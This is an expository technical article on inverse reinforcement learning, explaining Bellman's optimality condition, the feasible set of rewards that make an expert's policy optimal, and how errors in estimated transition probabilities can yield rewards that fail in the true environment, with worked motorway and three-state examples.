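# Bellman optimality and the correctness of rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

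## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and when is its output called correct?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that explains the behaviour of an agent that acts well, called the expert. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a numerical score for each situation the agent may be in, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. But for many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver weighs speed against following distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify how much weight each of these should get. Watching a competent driver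 is easier, so the learner infers the reward from the driver's behaviour.

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, so judging one requires a standard. By one standard, a reward is correct when the expert's way of acting is optimal for it in the environment where the expert really acts. Richard Bellman's condition defines optimality here.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models repeated choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

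Take a motorway reduced to two states: the road ahead is clear, or a lorry blocks it. In either state the driver can keep the lane or change it. Suppose the (invented) transition probabilities are these:

| State now | Action | Chance that the road is clear next | Chance that it is blocked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | keep lane | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| clear | change lane | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blocked | keep lane | 0.1 | 0.9 |
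| blocked | change lane | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The expert's policy in this example is to stay in lane when the road is clear and change lanes when a lorry is in front.

The value function V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

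The action value Q^π(s,a) differs in the first step only. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever π prescribes there, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Let the reward be 1 on a clear road and 0 on a blocked one, and let γ be 0.9. Under the expert's policy, the chance that the road is clear next is 0.8 from either state, so V(clear) = 1 + 0.9[0.8 V(clear) + 0.2 V(blocked)] and V(blocked) = 0.9[0.8 V(clear) + 0.2 V(blocked)]. Solving these gives V(clear) = 8.2 and V(blocked) = 7.2. If the driver departs from the expert's policy for one step and then returns to it, the value is lower. A needless lane change on a clear road gives 7.93 instead of 8.2, and staying behind the lorry gives 6.57 instead of 7.2.

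### Bellman's optimality condition

Those two comparisons are the whole of Bellman's optimality condition for this example. In every state, the policy's action must be at least as good as any other action followed by the same policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, writes it as

π(s) ∈ argmax over a of Q^π(s,a), for every state s.

The sign ∈ ("is one of") allows for ties, since another action may do equally well. R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving only the expected value of the state that each action leads to. The next section derives its inequalities from this step.

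The condition only rules out gains from departing from π for a single step, but this is enough to make π optimal among all policies. Suppose another policy departs from π several times. After its last departure it follows π, so by the condition, switching that action back to π's does not lower the total reward. The departure before it is now the last and can be removed the same way, and repeating this leaves only π. The argument extends to a policy that never stops departing because, with discounting, whatever it does after a sufficiently distant step changes the total arbitrarily little.

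Requiring optimality in every state is a strong condition, because it includes states that the expert seldom or never reaches, where a bad choice would usually have almost no effect on the total reward the expert receives.

### The problem turned round

The inverse problem is to find the reward, given the environment and the policy. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, start from an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem, look for the criterion functions that lead to that policy, and solve some simple cases. In 1964 the control theorist Kalman gave a complete analysis for a narrow class: a linear system and a linear controller, both constant over time, with measurable state variables, a single control variable and a quadratic loss. Within that class, a stable controller is optimal for some such loss if and only if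 its "return difference" has absolute value at least 1 at all frequencies. (Engineers obtain the return difference by cutting the feedback loop, sending a signal in at the cut and comparing it with what comes back.) Kalman wanted to find all the performance indices for which a given controller is optimal, and did not assume that there was only one.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that economists took up the problem in the 1970s because they wanted to infer people's utility from their choices. It mattered to them which candidate reward was the real one, because predicting behaviour under a new policy requires knowing the reward behind people's decisions. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policy environment changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict what they do under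 new rules.

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In his version, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and of what it senses, and a model of the environment. Russell already observed that the behaviour does not determine this function uniquely. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterise the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then give three algorithms for choosing one. Two assume that the whole policy is known, one with a reward listed state by state and the other with a reward built from given functions of the state. The third works from a finite number of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell call the size of the set "degeneracy" and treat it as the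 central difficulty. They address it with a heuristic, choosing rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

The motorway example shows how large the set can be. Suppose the clear road has any reward c and the blocked road any reward b. Under the expert's policy, the chances of a clear or blocked road next are the same from both states, so the two states' values differ by exactly c − b. Keeping the lane on a clear road then beats changing it by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) × (c − b), and changing lane behind a lorry beats staying by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) × (c − b). Bellman's condition therefore holds whenever c is at least b. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 500 and −3. Rewards of 4 and 4 also satisfy it, although equal rewards make every action equally good.

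Even more rewards are consistent with the expert's policy when the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. For example, a reward of 1 for doing what the expert does and 0 for anything else makes the expert's policy optimal in any environment. Cao and colleagues mention rewards of this kind as a pathological case, but they allow the reward for matching the expert to be any positive amount, which is slightly too broad. If the amount differs from state to state, an agent may gain by giving up a small reward now to reach a state where it collects large ones.

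### Four things one might want

What counts as success depends on what the user wants, and writers on the subject easily shift from one aim to another. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, lists recovering the teacher's latent reward as the goal of inverse reinforcement learning, alongside copying the teacher's policy directly and recovering the policy through the reward. The first formal problem that follows in the same lecture is to find a reward for which the teacher's policy is optimal, preferably a simple and robust one, which is a different and much easier task. There are four targets to distinguish.

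The most ambitious standard of correctness is to recover the true reward, the one the expert was optimising. This is the reward we need according to Lucas's argument, but behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify it. On the motorway, a driver who mildly dislikes lorries and a driver who is terrified of them follow the same policy, so even unlimited data on their driving there would not tell them apart. Cao and colleagues show that one can recover the true reward up to a constant if the expert chooses partly at random in a known way and the learner sees it act under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

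A reward is correct if the expert's policy satisfies Bellman's optimality condition for that reward under the true transition probabilities. Finding a correct reward is a more modest aim than finding the true one, which is correct if the expert is optimal but is usually one of infinitely many correct rewards. A reward is strictly correct if every action other than the expert's is strictly worse in every state, so that the expert's policy is the only optimal one. In the motorway example, this requires c to be greater than b, which excludes the coin-tossing case.

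Someone who only wants a machine to behave as the expert does may not need a reward. The direct method, behavioural cloning, uses the demonstrations to fit a rule that maps states to actions. It is weak in states that the demonstrations do not cover. Abbeel and Ng used a simple version as a baseline in their experiments. It repeats the expert's action in states that appear in the demonstrations and picks an action at random elsewhere. They also point out that replaying a recorded drive would fail on a highway, since the traffic is different each time.

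Their own aim was the fourth, a policy that earns as much as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. For any policy one can add up the discounted amount of each feature that it is expected to accumulate, which gives a vector μ(π), and the policy's value is then the product w · μ(π) with the unknown weights w. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose vector lies within a distance ε of the expert's. Then, for every w whose absolute entries sum to at most 1,

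|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖₂ ≤ ε.

So the learner can match the expert's expected reward without knowing the weights. In each round, the algorithm guesses weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin has shrunk to ε. It then mixes the listed policies at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the mixture's vector as close as possible to the expert's. The procedure does not require the expert to be optimal. The guessed weights serve only to find the policies, and Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the underlying reward.

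Success on one target does not guarantee success on another. Cloning a policy does not produce a reward function. Two drivers may spend the same discounted time on clear road, and so receive the same return, while choosing differently at many moments. A separate section covers the harder question of how far the expert's own policy can be recovered from a correct reward.

### Why the transition probabilities must be the true ones

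Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the second target a formal requirement for learning from samples. A learner estimates the transition probabilities from data, computes a reward from the estimates, and succeeds only if the expert's policy is optimal for that reward under the true transition probabilities. They write that no earlier work had guaranteed this, and they prove that a number of samples growing with the square of the number of states is enough when the problem has some slack. They also claim, to the best of their knowledge, the first algorithm with formal guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning. That claim holds only if inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a reward, because Abbeel and Ng had proved fifteen years earlier how many demonstrations suffice to come close to the expert's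 total reward.

A candidate reward is correct if the expert's policy is optimal for it in the true environment, though the learner has only an estimate of that environment. The candidate does not have to match the expert's own reward, so "true" here refers only to the environment.

Learners usually estimate transition probabilities by counting. The estimated chance of reaching s′ after action a in state s is the number of times the data show that transition, divided by the number of times they show a in s. As Cao and colleagues note, these ratios converge to the true probabilities if every pair of state and action occurs infinitely often. An expert that always takes the same action in a given state never produces such data. The motorway expert does not change lane on a clear road, so its trips provide no data for estimating what would happen if it did, although Bellman's condition requires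 comparing the two actions. Data on the other actions must come from another source. In their experiments, Komanduru and Honorio sampled trajectories with actions chosen uniformly at random.

Suppose a learner has only one observation of each action in each state, and all four are misleading. On a clear road, the driver who kept lane met a lorry and the one who changed lane did not. Behind a lorry, the driver who changed lane met another lorry, while the one who stayed put saw the lorry turn off. With the probabilities in the table, this happens in about one in 500 such samples. The resulting estimates imply that the expert's policy always leads to a lorry and the alternatives always avoid one. Under these estimates, a reward of 1 for the blocked road and 0 for the clear one satisfies Bellman's condition in both states, so the expert appears to seek out lorries. On the real motorway, the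 best policy for that reward is to change lane whenever the road is clear and stay put behind every lorry, which is the opposite of the expert's policy in both states.

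## Which rewards make the expert's policy optimal?

The two-state motorway needed only a line of algebra because the expert's action has the same consequences in both states. Usually the consequences depend on the state, and a reward in one state then changes the value of every state from which the agent might reach it. But the comparisons in Bellman's condition are still linear in the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use this linearity to derive a finite list of inequalities that a reward satisfies exactly when it is correct. Their result assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities (the next section covers estimates) and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

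### From Bellman's condition to a list of inequalities

The derivation starts by renaming the actions in each state so that the expert's policy is always to take a1. On the motorway, a1 then means keeping lane when the road is clear and changing lane when behind a lorry. Renaming an action doesn't change where it leads, so the problem stays the same.

Number the states from 1 to n and the actions from a1 to ak. For each action a, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities with one row per state, so that row i, written P_a(i), lists the chance of each next state after action a in state i. The reward R and the value function V are now columns of n numbers. Under the expert's policy, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

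V = R + γP_a1 V.

Collecting the terms in V gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Mansour (1999), in *The discounted value of policy π*, states that if a matrix Q has norm below 1, then I − Q has an inverse, equal to the infinite sum I + Q + Q² + …. Here Q is γP_a1, whose rows each add up to γ. The sum also shows that the inverse's entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j, each discounted by how late it comes, when the expert starts in state i.

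As before, the reward R(i) drops out of Bellman's condition, which reduces it to Oh's inequality P_a1(i)V ≥ P_a(i)V. Substituting the formula for V leaves an inequality in which only R is unknown:

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Komanduru and Honorio write F_ai for everything to the left of R, which shortens the condition to

F_ai · R ≥ 0, for every state i and every action a other than a1.

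For each state j, the comparison vector F_ai gives the expected number of extra discounted visits to j, counted from the next step, when the agent takes the expert's action a1 in state i instead of action a. Multiplying these extra visits by the rewards and summing gives F_ai · R. Since the visits are counted from one step later, the advantage of the expert's action, Q(i,a1) − Q(i,a), is γF_ai · R. The expert's policy is optimal when this advantage is at least zero for every state i and every action a other than a1, which gives n(k − 1) inequalities for n states and k actions.

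They are sufficient, because they restate Bellman's condition. They are also necessary. Suppose F_ai · R is negative for some action a in some state i. An agent that takes a on its first visit to i and follows the expert from then on earns more than the expert. Tel Aviv University's *Algorithms*, a set of course notes, completes the argument by observing that the same gain is available on every later visit, so the policy that always takes a in state i beats the expert's. (If γ is 0, the agent ignores the future and every state reward is correct. The inequalities matter only for γ above 0.)

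Now suppose that every inequality is strict, and take any policy that departs from the expert's in some state, perhaps only some of the time. Its value is lower than the expert's by the discounted sum of its losses at each departure, and every departure causes a loss. It therefore earns strictly less starting from that state, so the expert's policy is the only one that is optimal in every state. Conversely, if F_ai · R is exactly 0, switching to a in state i produces a second optimal policy. A reward is thus strictly correct precisely when all the inequalities are strict. If an action has the same transition probabilities as the expert's action in some state, then F_ai = 0, and no reward on states can make the expert's action strictly better there. Komanduru and Honorio assume that this never happens.

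### An example with three states

Consider an (invented) environment with three states and two actions. The expert always takes a1.

| State now | Action | Chance of state 1 next | Chance of state 2 next | Chance of state 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | a1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 or 3 | a2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | a2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The numbers make the comparison vectors easy to compute. An agent that takes a2 once and then returns to a1 has a different chance of being in each state at the next step, but one step later all three states are equally likely again. A single departure therefore has no effect beyond the next state, and the inverse matrix drops out. Algebraically, (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ equals I + γ/(1 − γ) P_a1, and the difference of two rows of probabilities, multiplied by P_a1, is zero. So F is simply the expert's row minus the alternative's, whatever the discount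 factor:

- in states 1 and 3, F = (0.133, 0.033, −0.167);
- in state 2, F = (−0.067, 0.233, −0.167).

Testing a reward now takes two multiplications.

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | F · R in states 1 and 3 | F · R in state 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.033 | 0.233 | strictly correct |
| (0, 0, −1) | 0.167 | 0.167 | strictly correct |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.133 | −0.067 | not correct |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0 | 0 | correct, but so is every other policy optimal |

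The expert's behaviour is consistent with seeking state 2 or avoiding state 3, but not with seeking only state 1. An agent seeking only state 1 would take a2 in state 2, because a2 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and a1 does so with probability 1/3.

Calculating the values directly gives the same answer. With γ = 0.9 and the reward (0, 1, 0), the expert's values are 3, 4 and 3. Taking a2 once in state 2 yields 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.79. The difference from 4 is 0.21, which is 0.9 × 0.233.

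### The shape of the feasible reward set

Researchers call the set of all correct rewards the feasible reward set. Each inequality confines R to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality. This set is a cone, so multiplying a correct reward by a positive number or adding two correct rewards gives another correct reward. In the example, a reward for seeking state 2 and a reward for avoiding state 3 can be combined in any proportions, and the result is still correct.

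Constant rewards always belong to the cone, because the entries of every comparison vector sum to zero. If every state has a reward of 1, every state has value 1/(1 − γ), so a1 and a lead to equally valuable states, and F_ai · R, which here is the sum of the entries of F_ai, is 0. Adding the same number to every state's reward therefore never affects correctness.

Only differences between the states' rewards now matter, so in the example we can set the reward of state 3 to zero and write x and y for the rewards of states 1 and 2. The two inequalities become y ≥ −4x and y ≥ (2/7)x. An expert that likes state 1 must like state 2 at least two sevenths as much, and one that dislikes state 1 must like state 2 at least four times as strongly as it dislikes state 1. This constraint is loose. If the three rewards were drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, a little under a third of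 the draws would be correct.

An algorithm can store the feasible set as inequalities and use them to test any given reward. The example has three inequalities, two of them identical. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) concludes that the set is only a theoretical tool because it contains infinitely many rewards and no algorithm can output them all, but testing a reward does not require listing the others. The paper's second objection, that every reward outside the set counts as equally wrong, is more serious. In the example, (1, 0, 0) fails narrowly in one state and (0, 0, 1) fails by 0.167 in all three, yet both are simply excluded.

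How much the expert's behaviour reveals depends on how the comparison vectors are arranged. Komanduru and Honorio classify problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Their classification works if one looks only within the subspace of vectors whose entries sum to zero, where all the comparison vectors lie, and considers non-constant rewards rather than non-zero ones. If the origin lies in the hull's interior within that subspace, no non-constant reward makes the expert's policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio write that no non-zero reward does, but a constant reward such as (4, 4, 4) is non-zero and always passes. Taken literally, their interior case never occurs, because the hull has no interior in the full space.

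With that correction, the origin is in the interior for a driver on the two-state motorway who never changes lane. Keeping lane is optimal on a clear road only if the clear road's reward is at least the blocked road's, and optimal behind a lorry only if the blocked road's reward is at least the clear road's. Both conditions hold only when the rewards are equal, so no reward that favours one state over the other makes this driver's policy optimal.

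If the origin lies on the boundary of the hull, non-constant correct rewards exist, but each leaves a tie somewhere. For example, with three states and two comparison vectors that point in opposite directions, a correct reward must be at right angles to both. Strictly correct rewards exist only when the origin lies outside the hull, as it does in the earlier three-state example and for the motorway driver who changes lane behind lorries.

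### How Ng and Russell's program selects a reward

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning as a choice function: given an environment and an expert, it selects one member of the feasible set. Ng and Russell's choice is the reward that solves this problem:

maximise Σᵢ min over a ≠ a1 of (F_ai · R) − λ‖R‖₁

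subject to F_ai · R ≥ 0 for all i and a ≠ a1, and |R(i)| ≤ Rmax for all i.

The constraints F_ai · R ≥ 0 ensure that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward. Among the rewards that satisfy them, maximising the sum favours those with a large total margin, across states, between the value of the expert's action and that of the best alternative. This disfavours constant rewards, for which every margin is zero.

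The program needs the limit Rmax because the feasible set is a cone. If a reward has a positive total margin, ten times that reward has ten times the margin, so without a limit there is no maximum. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the limit as R(s) ≤ Rmax, which still allows rewards to be arbitrarily negative. In the example, (0, 0, −1000) satisfies this limit for any positive Rmax and has a total margin of 500. The limit has to apply to absolute values, as in Komanduru and Honorio's statement of the program.

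The term λ‖R‖₁ is λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. It penalises large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the term also encourages a reward function that is non-zero in only a few states. Ng and Russell say that other heuristics may also work.

We can rewrite this problem as a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even with many variables. We replace each minimum with a new variable constrained to be at most every F_ai · R, and each absolute value with a new variable constrained to be at least both R(i) and −R(i).

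In the three-state example each state has only one alternative action, so the total margin is the sum of three comparison vectors times R, or 0.2R(1) + 0.3R(2) − 0.5R(3). With Rmax = 1, the solution depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty λ | Solution |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | (1, 1, −1) |
| between 0.2 and 0.3 | (0, 1, −1) |
| between 0.3 and 0.5 | (0, 0, −1) |
| above 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |

A large penalty thus brings back the empty solution that the program was meant to avoid. A larger penalty also does not always produce a different explanation. The reward (1, 1, −1) is (0, 0, −2) with 1 added to every state, so it describes the same preferences as (0, 0, −1). The reward (0, 1, 0) does not appear at any value of λ away from the switching points. Even if it was the expert's true reward, the program returns a reward that penalises state 3, because that gives wider margins. Nothing in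 the expert's behaviour supports that choice, but the returned reward is still correct, which is all that the constraints guarantee.

Because the program maximizes the sum of the margins, its solution can have a tie in one state if that allows wider margins in others. The solution may therefore not be strictly correct, even when strictly correct rewards exist.

### Rewards that depend on the action

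An obvious explanation for the driver who never changes lane is that changing lane takes effort. To express this, a reward r(s,a) must depend on the action as well as the state. Metelli and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the feasible set of such rewards.

Let V(s) be the expert's value in state s, and let A(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) be the amount an agent loses by taking a there once instead of following the expert. (Papers usually define the advantage the other way round, as Q − V, so their inequalities have the opposite sign.) Bellman's condition requires A to be zero for the expert's action and at least zero for every other. By definition, Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state, and solving for the reward gives

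r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a).

Every correct reward therefore has this form. We can also use the formula to construct correct rewards by choosing any number V(s) for each state and any non-negative number A(s,a) for each action that the expert does not take, setting A to zero for the expert's actions, and computing r. For the expert's actions, the formula becomes V(s) = r(s,a1) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a1) V(s′). The expert's value function under r is the only solution of these equations, so it equals the chosen V. Any other action is worth V(s) − A(s,a), which is at most V(s), so the expert's policy is optimal.

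For the lane-keeping driver, setting V to zero everywhere and A to 1 for changing lane and 0 for keeping it gives a reward of −1 for changing lane and 0 for keeping it. For any expert with one action per state, the same method gives the previous section's reward for matching the expert, minus a constant. This reward is strictly correct, though it explains little, as a later section discusses. A strictly correct reward therefore always exists for such an expert when rewards can depend on actions, whereas with state rewards its existence depends on how the comparison vectors are arranged.

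Metelli and colleagues add that if the expert takes a single action in each state, and A is positive for every action it does not take, then the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If the expert sometimes chooses at random between two actions, both must be equally good for its policy to be optimal, so any other way of mixing them is also optimal.

The earlier state rewards are the special case in which r(s,a) is the same for every action. This requires A(s,a) to offset the difference between the next states' values, which means A(s,a) equals γF · R. In the three-state example with R = (0, 1, 0) and γ = 0.9, V is (3, 4, 3) and A(s,a2) is (0.03, 0.21, 0.03). For a2 in state 2, the formula gives 4 − 2.79 − 0.21 = 1, which matches the reward of state 2.

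*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the formula to undiscounted tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, where rewards and values may change from step to step. The printed formula has a plus sign before the term for the next state's value, but it should be a minus sign, as in the restatement in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023).

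### The free values are potential shaping

The numbers V(s) in the formula can take any values without affecting which policies are optimal. A result from ordinary reinforcement learning explains why. Designers often add small rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, and they need these additions to leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that one addition that does so is a difference in potential. The designer assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′.

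Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If Φ = −V, the expected addition for taking action a in state s is V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), which is the part of the formula that contains V.

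So every correct reward consists of a penalty A for each departure from the expert's policy, plus potential shaping. The penalty depends only on which actions the expert takes. The shaping term depends on the transition probabilities, so errors in estimating them enter the reward through this term.

Shaping also makes degenerate rewards harder to recognise. If A is zero everywhere, every action ties in every state and all policies are optimal. Among state rewards in the three-state example, only the constants do this. Among rewards on states and actions, every choice of V gives one. Take V = (1, 0, 0) and γ = 0.9:

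| State | Reward for a1 | Reward for a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.18 |

Under this reward, every policy earns a total of 1 starting from state 1 and 0 starting from either of the other two, even though the reward seems to favor state 1 and, usually, a2. The totals are the same for every policy because each difference in immediate reward exactly offsets a difference in the chance of reaching state 1 next.

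Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, shaping is the only change of this kind guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. Many more transformations do so in a single known environment, because any penalty can change as long as it stays positive. A reward in the three-state example consists of six numbers. Shaping accounts for three degrees of freedom and the overall scale for one, but the feasible set has all six, three from the values and three from the penalties. So a learner who treats rewards as equivalent when they differ only by shaping and scale still has infinitely many strictly correct candidates to choose from.

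### The same set as a linear program

The remaining description of the feasible set compares whole policies instead of single actions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* because it extends readily to several imperfect experts. It uses the occupancy measure d(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s, scaled so that the frequencies sum to 1. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, an expert that starts in state 1 has frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for taking a1 in the three states, and zero for a2. A policy's total reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is r · d, the sum of each reward times its frequency.

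Suppose that some numbers v(s) satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′), for every state s and action a.

Then no policy can earn more than v(s) from state s, because at every step v covers the immediate reward and whatever may follow. If μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state, then (1 − γ)μ₀ · v is an upper limit on what any policy can earn, and the expert's r · d cannot exceed it. When the two are equal, the expert earns as much as is possible and its policy is optimal from the start. When the expert is optimal, the best achievable values are a v for which they are equal. A reward therefore makes the expert optimal, given μ₀, exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities above and

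(1 − γ)μ₀ · v − r · d = 0.

Finding the lowest upper limit v and finding the best occupancy measure d are dual linear programs, and the difference on the left is the duality gap. For R = (0, 1, 0), with a start in state 1, v = (3, 4, 3) satisfies the inequalities and both terms equal 0.3, so the gap is zero and the expert's policy is optimal. For R = (1, 0, 0), the expert earns 0.4, but a policy that takes a2 in state 2 earns 0.415. No v that satisfies the inequalities can then make the gap zero, so the expert's policy is not optimal for this reward.

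*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives a related result for costs. If the expert is optimal, the solutions of a dual linear program are exactly the costs in a chosen class under which the expert is optimal. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) allows the gap to be slightly above zero, partly because a learner can only estimate the frequencies and transition probabilities, and partly to include rewards for which the expert is nearly optimal.

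Kim and colleagues also require the entries of r to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. It still allows every pattern of preferences, because one can shift any non-constant reward so that its lowest entry is zero and then rescale it. It also allows the constant reward, which they list among the degenerate solutions.

The duality gap can be related to the explicit formula by writing A(s,a) for the amount by which v(s) exceeds the right-hand side of its inequality. The gap is then the sum of d(s,a) × A(s,a) over all states and actions. Neither factor is negative, so the gap is zero only if A is zero wherever d is positive, which means for every action the expert takes in a state it reaches. Metelli and colleagues place the same condition on A, but they also apply it to states the expert never reaches.

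In the three-state example the expert reaches every state, so the two conditions agree. They differ if, say, the motorway has a hard shoulder that the expert never drives onto. The expert's policy for the shoulder, which might be to stay there forever when it could rejoin the road, can then be suboptimal under a reward that still leaves a duality gap of zero. That reward fails Bellman's condition, which applies in every state.

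## Why can a reward fit the estimated transitions and fail the true ones?

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities usually estimates them and then treats the estimates as exact, which statisticians call a plug-in procedure. The learner counts transitions to form an estimated table P̂_a for each action. It then computes comparison vectors F̂_ai from these tables and looks for a reward R with F̂_ai · R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a other than the expert's. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this procedure to several agents acting together and describes the resulting set of rewards as only an estimate of the true feasible set.

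The estimated inequalities use observed transition frequencies in place of the true probabilities. A reward that satisfies them makes the expert's policy optimal in an environment where those frequencies are the real probabilities. The true inequalities have slightly different coefficients, so a reward can satisfy the estimated inequalities and violate the true ones.

### One trial out of ten

In the three-state example, the expert's action a1 leads to each state with probability 1/3. Suppose the learner knows every row of the tables except the one for a2 in state 2, which is really (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). It tries a2 there ten times and reaches state 1 three times, state 2 twice and state 3 five times. The likeliest result was 4, 1 and 5, so a single trial has gone differently. The estimated row is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and the reward (1, 0, 0), which failed the true test, now passes:

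| Transitions used | F for state 2 | F · R in states 1, 2 and 3, for R = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| true | (−0.067, 0.233, −0.167) | 0.133, −0.067, 0.133 |
| estimated | (0.033, 0.133, −0.167) | 0.133, 0.033, 0.133 |

The estimated probability that a2 leads to state 1 is 0.3, but the true probability is 0.4. Since the estimate is below a1's 1/3, a1 wrongly appears more likely than a2 to lead to state 1. The reward (1, 0, 0) fits the estimated transitions whenever a2 leads to state 1 at most three times in ten, which happens in 38% of samples.

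Whether the learner then returns a wrong reward depends on how it chooses among the rewards that pass under the estimates. With a penalty λ between 0.2 and 0.3, the estimates change the answer of Ng and Russell's program from (0, 1, −1) to (1, 0, −1), which reverses the order of states 1 and 2 but is still correct. A learner that assumes the expert is seeking a single state has three candidates. Under the estimates, (0, 0, 1) fails, while (1, 0, 0) passes with a total margin of 0.3 and (0, 1, 0) passes with 0.2. The learner picks (1, 0, 0) for its larger margin, but of the two only (0, 1, 0) is correct.

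The wrong reward is close to a correct one, provided rewards may depend on actions. If we subtract 0.09 from the reward for taking a2 in state 2, with γ = 0.9, the expert's policy becomes optimal in the true environment. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general bound of this kind. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it, for each state and action, by at most

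γ Σ |V(s′)(P(s′ | s,a) − P̂(s′ | s,a))|,

plus a term for actions that the learner wrongly attributes to the expert. Exchanging the two environments gives the bound in the other direction. But a small distance to a correct reward does not make a reward correct, because Bellman's condition has no tolerance.

### How an error spreads

An error in the row for an alternative action affects only one inequality. F_ai · R is the difference between two rows of probabilities multiplied by the expert's values V, so an error in the alternative's row changes F_ai · R by minus that error times V. In the example, the estimated row has 0.1 less probability on state 1 and 0.1 more on state 2 than the true row. State 1 is worth 1 more than state 2 under the reward (1, 0, 0), so the error raises F_ai · R by 0.1, from −0.067 to 0.033.

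Errors in the expert's own rows spread further, because every comparison vector contains the inverse (I − γP_a1)⁻¹. Subtracting the true equation for the expert's values from the estimated one gives

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP̂_a1)⁻¹ (P̂_a1 − P_a1) V.

The last two factors give the error in the next state's value, and the inverse multiplies it by the expected discounted number of visits to the state where it occurs. If the expert stays in that state for a long time, the same error counts again at every step.

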